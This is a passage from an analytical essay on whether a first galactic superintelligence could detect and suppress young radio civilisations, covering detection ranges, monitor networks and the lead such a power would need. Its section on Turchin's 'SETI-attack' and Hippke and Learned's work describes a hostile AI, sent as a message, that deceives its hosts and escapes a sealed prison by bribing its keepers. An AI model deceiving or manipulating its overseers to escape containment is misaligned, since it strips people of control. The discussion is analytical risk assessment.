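| The extra heat of a large city | 30 times the Earth–Sun distance |
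| A large satellite crossing the face of the Sun | 1.3 times the Earth–Sun distance |
| A large reflective satellite, found by radar | 0.14 times the Earth–Sun distance |
| A lander or rover on another world | 8,600 kilometres |

The distances span 13 orders of magnitude. Planetary radar has the longest range, about 2,000 times that of the best non-radio evidence. Apart from radar and deep-space links, only the lasers and the pollution would be detectable from the nearest star, 4.2 light years away.

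The figure of 4.0 light years for mobile masts needs correcting. With the power, bandwidth and telescope that Sheikh and colleagues describe, the formula gives about 0.8 light years. They say that the masts' effective power is probably higher than the 4 gigawatts they assume, but it would have to be 25 times that to give 4.0 light years. For deep-space links, they assume an effective power of only 965 megawatts, although the transmitter is 20 times as strong as the typical one that Fan and colleagues describe. They also assume a bandwidth of 0.01 hertz, where Fan and colleagues use 1,000. The low power shortens the range and the narrow bandwidth lengthens it, so the result is still reasonable. Fan and colleagues' transmitter would be detectable with the SKA receiver at about 97 light years.

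The figure of 12,000 light years for planetary radar is an upper limit, and it applies only inside the beam. Outside the beam, the radar is effectively undetectable. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that the Earth's rotation spreads such a signal over about a tenth of a hertz, which by Sheikh and colleagues' method would cut the range to about 6,700 light years. Sheikh and colleagues also leave out the broadening of narrow signals as they travel between the stars, which they say could be significant beyond a few thousand parsecs.

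### The dispute over leakage

In *Eavesdropping on Radio Broadcasts from Galactic Civilizations* (2007), Loeb and Zaldarriaga argued that astronomers would soon be able to overhear a society like ours. New observatories for studying hydrogen in the early universe happened to cover the frequencies that humans use for broadcasting. Loeb and Zaldarriaga calculated that these instruments, and eventually the Square Kilometre Array, could detect leakage from 10 to 500 parsecs away (roughly 30 to 1,600 light years). The signal would appear as a set of sharp tones at frequencies that no known atom or molecule emits. These tones would shift slightly up and down in frequency as the planet orbited its star.

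Billingham and Benford calculated that television leakage would reach Alpha Centauri about 70 times too weak for Parkes, a large radio telescope in Australia, to detect. Parkes would have to be within about half a light year of the Earth to pick it up. They also rejected the long listening times behind Loeb and Zaldarriaga's result. A listener can't average a television station's signal over weeks, they said, because the station points towards the listener for only about an hour before the Earth's rotation carries it out of view.

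This objection is weaker than it seems, because range depends on the fourth root of listening time. Listening for an hour instead of a continuous month cuts the range by a factor of about five, from 300 light years to about 60. A listener could also add together the passes from many days, since the same station reappears on a regular schedule. The disagreement is mostly about equipment. Billingham and Benford accept that a square kilometre of antenna would be enough at 50 light years, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues give the same range for the same area.

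The astronomer Seth Shostak claimed that anyone within a few hundred light years could find us with an antenna the size of Chicago. Billingham and Benford took Chicago's area as 24,800 square kilometres and estimated that such an antenna would cost 60 trillion dollars, close to the world's annual output. But they also estimated that finding us from 50 light years away would take an antenna of one square kilometre. The area needed grows with the square of the distance, so an antenna for 300 light years would need only 36 square kilometres. At the same price per square metre, it would cost about 86 billion dollars. That would be an extraordinary telescope for us to build, but the cost is hardly a reason to think that nobody could build one.

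Duncan Forgan and Robert Nichol raised a different objection in 2010. According to Billingham and Benford, they argued that even if Loeb and Zaldarriaga were right about the range, we would be very unlikely to overhear anyone, because a society would also have to be within that range and transmitting at the right time. By Wandel's estimates, if the Galaxy produces one new radio society a year, which is optimistic, and each transmits for 10,000 years, the chance that one is broadcasting within 100 light years of us is about one in a thousand.

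The other dispute is about radar. Billingham and Benford assumed that Arecibo's beam covered a hundred-thousandth of the sky and that about 2,000 roughly Sun-like stars lie within 100 light years, so one of them would be in the beam 2 per cent of the time. They also assumed that the radar sent a steady narrow tone for only one hour a year, a ten-thousandth of the time. Together these give a one in 500,000 chance that, at any given moment, the radar is sending the tone towards one of those stars. They thought even this too high, partly because astronomers pointed the radar mostly near the plane of the planets' orbits.

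Both inputs look wrong, in opposite directions. The antenna gain that Haqq-Misra and colleagues quote implies a beam about a thousand times narrower than assumed. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) reports more than 85 hours of such tones sent over about 20 years, which is over four hours a year for one researcher at one antenna. According to the same paper, nearly all of the more than 1,000 radar detections of asteroids since 1990 also required such tones.

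The estimate also gives only the chance that a beam is on some nearby star at one moment, whereas a power that never stops listening needs a beam to cross one of its receivers only once. Zaitsev (2008), in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, counted about 1,400 sets of radar transmissions, which had covered about 0.2 per cent of the sky. If the stars were spread evenly, the beams would cross three or four of the 2,000 nearby ones. They would eventually cross more than a million of the roughly one billion planetary systems within 12,000 light years. A power with receivers in most of those systems would therefore almost certainly receive our radar, even though any one system is very unlikely to.

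Zaitsev was defending deliberate messages to other stars, which some people wanted to ban for fear of attracting a hostile civilisation. He counted only 16 sets of these messages. The radar had covered about 2,000 times as much sky and had transmitted for 500 times as long in total. He multiplied the two figures and concluded that such a civilisation was a million times as likely to detect the radar as the messages. A ban on messages would therefore be pointless without a ban on radar, which we need for tracking dangerous asteroids.

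The figure of a million is too high, because the radar covered more sky largely by being on for longer. If the beams are equally wide, a listener who watches all the time is 2,000 times as likely to be in a radar beam at some point as in a message beam, while one who looks at a single random moment is 500 times as likely. Senders also aim their messages at stars, as Billingham and Benford point out, while radar astronomers aim at asteroids. Zaitsev's more modest claim, that radar has exposed us far more than the messages have, still holds.

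### What a superintelligence could add

Almost all of these ranges assume receivers that humans have built or could soon build, but a first power could build much larger ones. If a square kilometre of antenna can detect a television carrier at 50 light years, a million square kilometres could detect it at 50,000, which is half the width of the Galaxy. An antenna that size, a square 1,000 kilometres on each side, would weigh 10 billion tonnes at ten kilograms per square metre. That is about one part in 33 billion of the mass of Mercury, the planet that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed to dismantle for their launchers. Narrow tones broaden over such distances, so the antenna would have to be larger still, but a power able to dismantle planets would have plenty of material.

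The power could also use a star as a lens, because a star's gravity bends radio waves that pass close to it. Waves passing the Sun come to a focus at about 550 times the Earth–Sun distance and beyond. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a small receiver there could in principle collect about a million times the usual flux and so detect signals from a thousand times as far away. The Sun's hot outer atmosphere would reduce the gain. Each receiver could observe only a tiny patch of sky directly behind the Sun, so this method suits a power that already knows which planet it wants to watch.

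Listening for longer helps least, but it is easy for a patient power. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, proposes listening for about 1,000 hours to the combined, noise-like output of a whole planet. Narrow tones are difficult to observe for long because they drift in frequency as a planet moves, but this drift hardly affects a broad signal. Garrett estimates that a network including the full SKA could then detect a society with a thousand times our present leakage at about 100 parsecs. By the same calculation, today's Earth would be detectable at about 10 light years. The listener would also have to separate the Earth from the Sun, a strong source of radio noise. Saide and colleagues say that antennas 100 kilometres apart could do this from Barnard's star, 6 light years away.

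Greater intelligence would itself extend the range. A receiver can detect a much weaker signal by searching for its exact form than by searching for any excess of noise. Garrett notes that there are too many possible forms for our computers to run such a search on a large scale. A superintelligence could test many more of them, especially if it had already studied the early technology of other young societies.

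The power could place many modest arrays around the Galaxy instead of building one enormous one. About 20 million stations, each with a square kilometre of antenna, could keep every star within 50 light years of a receiver, so a signal would reach the nearest one within 50 years. This would take about 20 times as much antenna area as the single giant array, but only one station for every 5,000 systems. A monitor in the young society's own system would need very little antenna area. Even the all-sky survey in California, which could not detect an early-warning radar at the distance of the nearest star, could detect one at the distance of the outer Solar System.

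Step 4 is therefore plausible if the power already runs a network of receivers or one very large array, but much less so if it listens from one star with telescopes like ours. Across most of the Galaxy, detection would depend mainly on the listening equipment the power had built and kept running, although the argument tends to treat it as something a young society brings on itself by broadcasting.

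### A short or noise-like radio phase

A society may emit strong radio signals for only a short time. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, points out that the Earth went from a few powerful, narrowband broadcasting antennas to billions of weak, broadband digital devices within 50 years. In *SETI's blind spot* (2026), he dates the period of strong signals to roughly 1930 to 1990. Most searches for other civilisations still look for the older, narrowband signals. According to *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026), a transmitter that spreads its power over thousands or billions of hertz is effectively invisible to searches for tones about a hertz wide.

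Garrett turns this into a simple model. Suppose that a society's technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and that observers can detect it only while its level lies between *K*<sub>min</sub> and *K*<sub>max</sub>. Below the lower level its signals are too weak, and above the upper one it uses methods the observers don't know how to detect. The detectable period lasts

τ = (1/α) × ln(*K*<sub>max</sub> / *K*<sub>min</sub>).

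Garrett assumes that the upper level of detectable technology is a million times the lower, or about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 100 years, a society is detectable for about 2,000 years. A doubling time of 25 years gives about 500 years, and one of 5 years gives about 100. A society run by a machine that doubles its abilities every year or faster would be detectable for 20 years or less. Widening the range to a factor of a trillion only doubles these times.

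By Wandel's formula, if radio societies last 100 years instead of 10,000, the chance that one is broadcasting within 100 light years falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. Such short lifetimes could explain why we haven't detected anyone, which is the question Garrett set out to answer.

A short detectable period does much less to hide a young society from a first superintelligence. *K*<sub>min</sub> and *K*<sub>max</sub> depend on the observer's instruments as much as on the society's technology, and Garrett sets them by ours. A superintelligence could detect weaker signals, which lowers *K*<sub>min</sub>, and it has presumably already used and understood most of the technologies that a younger society will adopt, which raises *K*<sub>max</sub>. For such an observer, the detectable period might begin with the first strong transmitters and never end. Even a short period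 is easier to catch by listening continuously. Astronomers who look at a star for an hour could easily miss its sixty years of television signals, but a station that has watched the same star for a million years would be much less likely to miss them.

It is also not certain that societies grow quieter. Garrett himself mentions beacons that might outlast their builders, and old equipment that nobody replaces. Billingham and Benford expect that we may one day use microwave beams to send power through space or push spacecraft, with an effective radiated power of around 10<sup>17</sup> watts. That is 5,000 times Arecibo's, so with the same bandwidth and receiver, the range would be about 70 times as great. A society that spread into its own planetary system might use such beams every day.

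### Signs of life before radio

A society that kept complete radio silence could still live on a planet that anyone with a good enough telescope would notice. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms keep the Earth's air full of oxygen, a reactive gas that would largely disappear if nothing replaced it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues date the first rise in atmospheric oxygen to about 2.4 billion years ago. The level stayed low for much of the time since, but it has been high for several hundred million years, whereas strong radio transmitters have existed for about a century. Starlight reflected from the planet also constantly travels out in most directions, so an observer doesn't need to be inside a narrow beam.

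Oxygen alone doesn't reveal a society, since Earth had life and no technology for nearly all of the past 2.4 billion years. This weakens some writers' argument that silence would not protect us because anyone who could detect our radio could already have found the planet by its light. Wandel estimates that if life arises on at least one in a thousand suitable planets, the Galaxy could have millions to billions of living planets, with the nearest between 10 and 100 light years away. Even on optimistic assumptions, he puts the nearest radio society thousands of light years away, so a power that treated every oxygen-rich planet as a rival would spend most of its effort on microbes.

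The superintelligence could instead use oxygen to decide where to put its monitors. A monitor orbiting a planet with oxygen in its air could track changes on the surface and in the atmosphere that a distant telescope would miss. Sheikh and colleagues note that farming may have begun to alter the Earth's carbon dioxide and methane levels 6,000 to 7,000 years ago, although researchers still debate how much of the change humans caused. A monitor that had arrived by then could have photographed the fields thousands of years before Guglielmo Marconi sent his first radio message in 1895.

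## From hearing a society to reaching it

A first power that hears a young society still has to reach it, and the society keeps developing in the meantime. Radio waves take *d* years to cross *d* light years. If the power responds at once with a craft that travels at a fraction *v* of light speed, the craft needs another *d*/*v* years, so it arrives *d* + *d*/*v* years after the society's first broadcasts. If the society is now *T* years into its radio age, such a craft can have reached it only from within

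*d* = *T* × *v* / (1 + *v*).

*Intelligent Responses to Our Technological Signals* (Siraj and Loeb, 2021) and *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (Wandel, 2022) both use this limit to argue that we should not expect a response to our broadcasts yet. For a society 100 years into its radio age, the limit is about 9 light years if the craft travels at a tenth of light speed and 33 if it travels at half. For a radio reply (*v* = 1), the limit is 50 light years. A craft travelling at less than about 0.04 of light speed would not have arrived yet, even from the nearest star.

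These distances assume that the power notices the earliest broadcasts and launches a craft immediately. If it took 20 years to confirm the signal and prepare the craft, the 9 light years would shrink to about 7. The distances also depend on the starting date. Wandel counts from the 1930s, when humans began to use short waves that could pass through the upper atmosphere into space, while Siraj and Loeb allow 132 years, which extends the range of the slower craft from 9 to 12 light years.

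### How few stars are close enough

The number of stars within range is the volume of a sphere, (4/3)π*d*³, multiplied by the density of stars. Wandel takes the density near the Sun to be 0.004 stars per cubic light year. In a more recent census, *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era*, Reylé, Jardine and colleagues (2023) list 371 stars within 10 parsecs (32.6 light years), or about 0.0026 per cubic light year. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (2023) implies almost the same density for a volume eight times as large.

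| Response | Greatest distance after 100 years | Stars at 0.004 per cubic light year | Stars at 0.0026 per cubic light year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft at 10% of light speed | 9 light years | 12 | 8 |
| Craft at 50% of light speed | 33 light years | 600 | 400 |
| Radio message | 50 light years | 2,000 | 1,300 |

ESA's *Guide to our galaxy* says the Galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, and ESA's *Anatomy of the Milky Way* (2016) says a few hundred billion. Even with the lower total and the higher density, only one star in 50 million is close enough for a radio reply to have reached us, and about one in eight billion is close enough for the slower craft.

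Most of those few stars have probably never been in one of our stronger beams. Derrick and Isaacson (2023), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, worked out which stars lie behind five spacecraft leaving the Solar System, since NASA's beams to them carry on into space. Even if the antennas had transmitted constantly, these beams would so far have reached only four objects in the paper's catalogue: two red dwarfs, a white dwarf and a brown dwarf. The white dwarf, 28 light years away, was in a beam for three and a half days in 2002. If a first power had a station there, its radio reply could reach us in 2029. A craft that left in 2002 would arrive around 2058 at half the speed of light, or 2280 at a tenth.

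The delay grows in proportion to distance. A craft that travels at a tenth of light speed from 100 light years away arrives 1,100 years after the society's first broadcasts, and from 10,000 light years away it arrives after 110,000 years. The craft can receive the society's later signals on the way, but it can't pick up heavier equipment if it learns that it needs it.

Wandel uses the delay to define the Contact Era, the age at which a radio society becomes likely to receive a visit. If *N* civilisations are spread evenly through a disc 100,000 light years across, neighbours are roughly 100,000/√*N* light years apart. The wait in years for a craft is that distance multiplied by (1 + 1/*v*), where *v* is the craft's speed as a fraction of light speed. With 10,000 civilisations and craft at a tenth of light speed, the wait is about 11,000 years. For a lone first power, *N* is 1 and the wait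 could be as long as 1.1 million years. Siraj and Loeb instead treat our own history as typical, and conclude that we should not expect a probe at the same speed for about 8,000 years.

Both calculations assume that civilisations respond from their home stars. If a power has outposts, *d* is instead the distance to the nearest one with a craft ready. A power with a distant capital can therefore stop a radio society early only if it has already placed monitors nearby.

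### How many monitors it would take

Suppose the power wants a craft to reach any new radio society within a century of its first broadcasts, and its craft travel at a tenth of light speed. Every star then has to be within 9 light years of a monitor. At the higher density, each monitor covers about 12 stars, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars needs about 8 billion monitors. ESA's dimensions for the Galaxy give a similar answer. The thin disc, 100,000 light years across and 700 high, has the volume of about 1.7 billion spheres of that size, and the thick disc, 3,000 light years high, has the volume of about 7.5 billion. Spheres have to overlap to cover a volume, so the number of monitors needed would be about 50% higher.

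Responding therefore takes far more stations than listening. A network of 20 million receivers could keep every star within 50 light years of a receiver, but a signal from that distance would take 50 years to arrive, and a craft sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 500. If craft travel at half the speed of light, each monitor covers nearly 50 times the volume, and the Galaxy needs between tens of millions and a few hundred million monitors. Allowing 1,000 years for a response instead of 100 reduces the number of slower craft needed by a factor of about a thousand.

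Billions of machines would still be feasible if they copied themselves, because one becomes 8 billion after 33 doublings. If each weighed 500 tonnes, like Freitas's self-copying machine, all 8 billion together would weigh about as much as an asteroid 15 kilometres across. Time is a tighter constraint, because the monitors have to be in place before the society builds its first transmitter, and spreading across the Galaxy by short hops takes a million years or more.

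The network would also have to replace monitors as they wore out. If each lasted a million years, 8 billion monitors would need about 8,000 replacements a year. At the error rate assumed earlier, one copy in 100,000, the Galaxy would gain about eight faulty monitors every century for as long as the power maintained the network.

### What a monitor would have to decide alone

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed a peaceful version of the monitor. Astronomers were preparing to search for beams from more advanced societies when Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, suggested that such societies might use robot probes instead. As Time described the idea, a probe would travel to a promising nearby star and enter an orbit where it might meet a planet warm enough for life. If it picked up radio signals, it would send them back to the planet to reveal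 its presence. The inhabitants could answer by repeating the signal again, and after some tests the probe would begin its message.

The first power's monitor could be the same machine as Bracewell's probe, with different orders. Bracewell's probe avoids the long delay because it is already in the system, and it listens for radio signals to tell when somebody is there to talk to. Benford's deadly probes use the same signals to choose a target.

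A mistake by Bracewell's probe would do little harm, since the worst result might be an unanswered greeting. A monitor with orders to stop a civilisation would have to make far more dangerous decisions, and it could not ask for help. If the capital were 10,000 light years away, an answer would take 20,000 years. The power would therefore have to set its policy long before it knew anything about the society.

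The monitor would need orders for distinguishing a radio society from a natural source of radio noise, one of the power's own lost machines, or the outpost of another power that might retaliate. It would also need orders for judging how dangerous the society is and how long it can safely wait. If the society has rival governments, the monitor must decide whether the acts of one justify action against all of them.

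Elimination is the easiest policy to write down in advance. Under containment, a monitor has to keep deciding which rockets, laboratories and machines to allow for as long as the society exists. A power that chose containment would therefore have to give its monitor more intelligence and discretion, and the monitor might then become a threat itself.

A monitor also needs enough force to carry out its orders. Freitas's machine would take 500 years to make one copy, so such a monitor could not build an army within a century. It would have to store weapons for millions of years or copy itself much faster, and either would make it more dangerous if something went wrong.

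With so many monitors, false alarms would be a problem. If each of 8 billion monitors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of mistaking something natural for a radio society, there would be 8,000 false alarms a year. Even if the Galaxy produced one new radio society a year, a rate that Wandel considered optimistic in his earlier work, false alarms would outnumber real ones by 8,000 to 1. They would do little harm if monitors responded first by taking a closer look. But if monitors attacked first, they could hit the wrong target or reveal the network to a power that nobody had noticed. Stricter rules for deciding what counts as a society would reduce the false alarms, but the monitors would then miss some real societies or find them later.

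Capture raises a similar conflict. A monitor that could only watch and report would teach its captors little of use in a war, but it could not stop them. One that could build an army from an asteroid would be dangerous in their hands. The power might design the monitor to destroy itself if anyone tampered with it, but that would leave the society unguarded. In a network with one monitor for every dozen stars, the nearest neighbour would be some 15 light years away. A replacement sent from there at a tenth of light speed would arrive about 165 years after the first monitor went silent.

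### When radio would matter

The argument that radio reveals young societies has a problem whether the power has many monitors or few. If it has one in every planetary system, it hardly needs radio, because the monitor could have seen a society's farms and cities long before the society began transmitting. If the monitors are hundreds of light years apart, radio may well reveal the society, but the nearest craft will arrive thousands of years later.

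Between these extremes, radio can determine whether a monitor arrives in time. Suppose the nearest monitor is 5 light years away. It may be too far away to see roads or city lights, but it can pick up strong transmitters, and at a tenth of light speed it can arrive 55 years after the first broadcast. A society that never used strong transmitters might go unnoticed until much later. The range of distances at which radio matters depends on how soon the society becomes too strong to stop. Even if that took 250 years, the time Kurzweil allowed for the whole rise from messengers on horseback, a craft travelling at a tenth of light speed would have to start from within 23 light years.

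It is not obvious why a power would space its monitors like this. Going from 8 billion machines to 100 billion, one for every star, takes fewer than four more doublings. If a power can make enough copies for the thin network, the full one is hardly more difficult. It might still choose a thin network, because fewer monitors mean fewer to capture, fewer faulty copies and less for other powers to notice.

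Radio could also matter in a fully occupied galaxy if the monitors were dormant. A machine that has to last a million years would wear out more slowly if it shut down its telescopes and engines and left only a simple receiver running. A steady, narrowband radio signal would then wake it. Such a signal is a good trigger because few natural sources resemble it and the receiver doesn't have to point at the right part of the planet. But the power could also use other triggers, such as the flash of a nuclear explosion or the launch of a spacecraft, so a society that kept radio silence could still wake the monitor.

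In both cases the radio signal triggers a machine that the power sent long before. The society's broadcasts therefore play a narrower role than step 4 suggests. They affect when the power acts, and sometimes whether it acts in time, but they do not cause it to cross the Galaxy.

### Sending a message instead of a craft

A power could avoid most of the delay by sending information instead of a craft. A message to a society 1,000 light years away would arrive 2,000 years after that society's first broadcasts, while a craft travelling at a tenth of light speed would arrive 11,000 years after them.

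The power need not wait for those broadcasts. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes a "SETI-attack", named after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The attacker transmits a harmful message continuously, so the signal may already be reaching a planet when its inhabitants build their first radio telescope. A society can then fall victim by receiving the message, even if it has never broadcast anything.

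In the attack Turchin describes, a conspicuous beacon, perhaps a star surrounded by artificial structures, attracts the attention of astronomers. Near it they find a weaker transmitter that repeats a long string of binary digits. The receivers learn a set of symbols from simple pictures, such as a transistor shown beside its symbol. The message then gives circuit diagrams for a basic computer, followed by a program to run on it, an artificial intelligence able to improve itself. The receivers could simulate the alien computer on one of their own instead of building it. At 100 bits per second, a one-gigabyte program would take about two and a half years to receive.

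The message also needs to tempt its recipients into running the program, perhaps by promising cures for disease, power over rivals, protection from an invented enemy or access to a galactic library. Turchin expects much of the pressure to run it to come from competition, because each government would fear that another already had. Once running, the intelligence would deceive its hosts, gain control of their industry and turn the planetary system into another transmitter. The astronomer Fred Hoyle used a similar plot in his novel *A for Andromeda*, in which a computer built from alien instructions proves hostile.

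Turchin argues that hostile messages would become common even if few civilisations sent them on purpose. He estimates that humans spend about a hundred-millionth of their resources on messages to the stars, while a civilisation taken over by such a message would spend a large share. One such civilisation might send as many signals as ten million ordinary ones. The estimate shows why a self-copying message could crowd out others, but it assumes that the attack has already worked at least once.

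A first power that only wanted to suppress a society would not need its message to copy itself. It could send instructions for building a bomb disguised as an energy source. Turchin thinks such messages would be rarer, because a society that destroys itself can't pass them on, but a sender with its own transmitters would not need it to.

### Why the receiver has to cooperate

A radio signal by itself only produces a faint current in a society's antennas. For the attack to succeed, somebody has to decode the message and then run the program or follow the instructions. According to Turchin, the physicist Richard Carrigan suggested that a signal might, without anyone's help, infect the computers that analysed it. Programmers replied that computers keep data separate from programs, and that an alien could not guess the structure of software it had never seen.

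The delay formula makes such a guess even less likely to succeed. Personal computers have been common for about 45 years, so only a sender within about 23 light years could have learned of them and had a reply reach us by now. For an operating system released ten years ago, the limit is 5 light years, and only the Alpha Centauri system is that close. A hostile message from further away would need to include instructions for running it, and its receivers would have to be willing to follow them.

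Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, accept that people could safely examine a short picture on paper, unless its meaning was itself harmful. Reading a large message would probably require a computer, and if the sender had compressed it, the receivers would have to run the sender's instructions to unpack it. Hippke and Learned imagine a government that runs an alien intelligence in a sealed computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The intelligence offers a cure for cancer in exchange for slightly more computing power, or offers to save a guard's dying daughter. They conclude that no such prison is perfect and that the intelligence would eventually escape.

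That conclusion applies only if the keepers go on running the program. A 1 per cent chance of escape each year adds up to a 63 per cent chance within a century, but the intelligence cannot escape if the keepers never start it. Hippke and Learned themselves encourage people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Turchin is more cautious and recommends that nobody run alien code or follow alien instructions. He doubts that everyone would obey, since among tens of thousands of people with a copy of the message, somebody would probably run it out of curiosity.

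Messages are an unreliable way to suppress every society because they need the recipient's cooperation. A society that never listens survives. So does one that studies the message without acting on it, and it also learns that it has an enemy and might learn something useful from the enemy's program. The sender can't know the outcome until news comes back, and by then the society may be able to defend itself. Turchin thinks the stage in which a society has computers and radio telescopes but no powerful artificial intelligence may last only a few decades. A power that waited for broadcasts before replying would miss that stage in all but its nearest neighbours.

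Turchin expects messages to be most useful where craft are slow and distances are great, particularly between galaxies. A message to a society 100 million light years away would arrive 100 million years before a craft travelling at half the speed of light. Craft travelling at almost light speed would arrive shortly after the message, leaving little reason to send it. He also thinks the attack works best if young societies appear often and most of them die out, since otherwise they would have spread and become attackers themselves. He admits that such combinations of conditions are not very probable.

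One contributor to an online forum proposed that we warn other civilisations about this weakness while we still control our transmitters. If people on Earth build a superintelligence they can't control, it might send programs of this kind to anyone who is listening. The warning would advise others never to run code or build anything described in a message from Earth until they have verified who sent it. It might also make taking over the Earth less attractive to the superintelligence, because other civilisations would be harder to capture. The contributor recognised that the warning might lead others to distrust our signals even if our machines turned out to be safe.

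The advice would be worth following even if the receivers didn't trust the warning, since they could ignore a stranger's program without trusting anyone. Getting the warning to them would be harder. The contributor wanted to aim at distant targets such as the Andromeda Galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, because nearby civilisations probably know about us already. The warning would arrive 2.5 million years before craft travelling at half the speed of light, but it would beat a hostile message only by the interval between the two transmissions, since both would travel at light speed. The Square Kilometre Array could detect a radar like Arecibo's from 12,000 light years away, and Andromeda is about 200 times as far. Listeners there would need more than 40,000 times the array's collecting area just to notice a plain tone, and even more to read a warning.

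## Whether one power could hold a galaxy

To suppress young societies throughout a galaxy, a first power would have to spread before a rival of equal power arose, and then keep its colonies following one policy for as long as new societies could appear. Whether it could spread in time depends on how long it would be alone.

### How long the first civilisation might be alone

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, considered how the first successful civilisation might influence all the later ones within its reach. He simulated when civilisations arise and found that the earliest could have had the Galaxy to themselves for "immense epochs". Forgan (2011) writes in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* that in Hair's model the first civilisation could be alone for up to 300 million years.

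The model draws each civilisation's date from a bell curve centred on 13 billion years, close to the present age of the universe. Hair tried between 100 and 10,000 civilisations, with standard deviations from 650 million to 1.5 billion years. He ran each version 100 times, and Forgan repeated each with 10,000 runs.

Three hundred million years is closer to a typical gap than to an upper limit. For 10,000 civilisations and the widest curve, the average gap between the first and the second is about 370 million years, and Forgan's longest gap was about 2 billion years. The gap is so long because the first civilisation arises in the thin tail of the curve, whereas at the peak a new one arises about every 380,000 years. Nobody knows whether real civilisations follow such a curve, since we have only one date.

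### Forgan's broken chain

Forgan objected that a civilisation's influence can't travel faster than light. If the first civilisation dies, its culture survives only if each civilisation passes it to the next in time. Forgan dated a civilisation's arrival from when it could first receive interstellar messages, and for each one and its successor he calculated

*H* = *c*²*t*² − *d*²,

where *t* is the time between their arrivals, *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is positive, the older civilisation's signals can reach the younger one before it is able to receive them. If *H* is negative, the younger one develops its own customs first. For two civilisations 20,000 light years apart, a gap of 50,000 years leaves 30,000 years to spare, while a gap of 15,000 years breaks the chain.

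In his simplest model, Forgan placed the civilisations at random in a flat ring, 7 to 9 kiloparsecs (roughly 23,000 to 29,000 light years) from the Galaxy's centre. *H* switched repeatedly between positive and negative, and its average was consistent with zero. He also ran a more detailed simulation, in which complex life was rare, 30 times and found at least one break in every run. He concluded that the first civilisation's influence would not last unless some very long-lived civilisation repaired the chain.

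Forgan's numbers seem to contain an error. Early in the detailed simulation, *H* is about 2,000 square kiloparsecs, which he equates with about 50 million years of signalling. The square root of that area is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in about 146,000 years. His figure is some 300 times too large, as it would be if light took a million years to travel one kiloparsec.

At the true speed of light, far fewer links in the chain would break. Two random points on Forgan's ring are about 33,000 light years apart on average. With 10,000 civilisations and the widest curve, about 600 links would break. With 100 civilisations, about 94 per cent of runs would have no break. Forgan's conclusion therefore holds only for a crowded galaxy.

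*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) models civilisations with limited lifetimes and sorts them into groups. The first civilisation to arise leads the first group. Every later civilisation joins if the leader's signals could reach it before it arose and their lifetimes allow them to communicate. The earliest of those left over leads a second group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to one. Forgan ran the model 30 times for each combination of settings and averaged the number of groups.

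In Forgan's paper, a single group was most likely when civilisations were numerous, arose close together in time and lasted a long time. With 500 civilisations, the results section gives a minimum average lifetime of about 250,000 years, while the abstract gives several million. The longer figure is more plausible, because even with Forgan's narrowest distribution of arrival times, which has a standard deviation of a million years, the 500 arrivals are spread over about 6 million years. A leader that lasted 250,000 years would be extinct before most of the others arose.

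Forgan also reports that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation failed to unite the Galaxy. But he tested this by letting lifetimes vary widely around a low average, so the long-lived civilisation was not necessarily the first. By his rule, a first civilisation that never died would recruit every other civilisation except those that arose before its first signals reached them. Since his modelled galaxy is about 65,000 light years across, that would exclude only civilisations that arose within about 65,000 years of the first.

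### When a lead is long enough

Forgan's civilisations stay at home and affect each other only through signals. A first power that wants to stop its rivals needs machines at the rival's planet, which takes longer than sending a signal. But once the machines are in place, they can do more than persuade. The power prevents a rival from developing freely if

lead > distance / front speed,

where the lead is the time between the start of the power's expansion and the rival's arrival. The table gives the lead it needs at three speeds. The middle row uses the earlier example of probes that stop to copy themselves every 10 light years, and the last uses Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' upper limit for settlements that drift with their stars.

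| How the power spreads | Rival 10,000 light years away | 50,000 light years | 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals only | 10,000 years | 50,000 years | 100,000 years |
| Front at 5% of light speed | 200,000 years | 1 million years | 2 million years |
| Drifting settlements | 30 million years | 150 million years | 300 million years |

Even a long head start can fall slightly short. At 5 per cent of light speed, the power's machines take a million years to travel 50,000 light years. If a rival arises at that distance 900,000 years after the expansion starts, it has 100,000 years to develop before they arrive. If a society needs only a few centuries to go from its first transmitters to superintelligence, the machines will meet an equal.

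Hair's gaps between civilisations would give a power with self-copying probes more than enough time to cross the Galaxy. If the average gap is 370 million years, the chance that a second civilisation arises in the first 2 million years is about 0.5 per cent. Drifting settlements would often be too slow, because their crossing might take about as long as the second civilisation took to appear.

If civilisations arise at close to the same time, the first can't rely on its lead. With 500 civilisations and a standard deviation of a million years in their arrival times, about 75 more would arise during the 2 million years that the front took to cross the Galaxy, minus any whose planets it reached before they arose. The close timing that helps Forgan's short-lived civilisations form one club would therefore make it hard for an expanding power to dominate. Forgan thinks such timing unlikely, because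 something would have to synchronise evolution on planets throughout the Galaxy. Gamma-ray bursts might reset life in one region, but they sterilise planets only within a few kiloparsecs.

### Orders that take 100,000 years

A power that had filled the Galaxy could not govern it from a capital, because an order would take up to 100,000 years to cross it. If a colony 50,000 light years away rebelled, the news would take 50,000 years to reach the capital, and craft sent at a tenth of light speed would arrive 550,000 years after the rebellion.

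Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a single decision-making agency. A galaxy could have one only if its colonies would make the same decisions without consulting each other, which would require them to keep the same goals.

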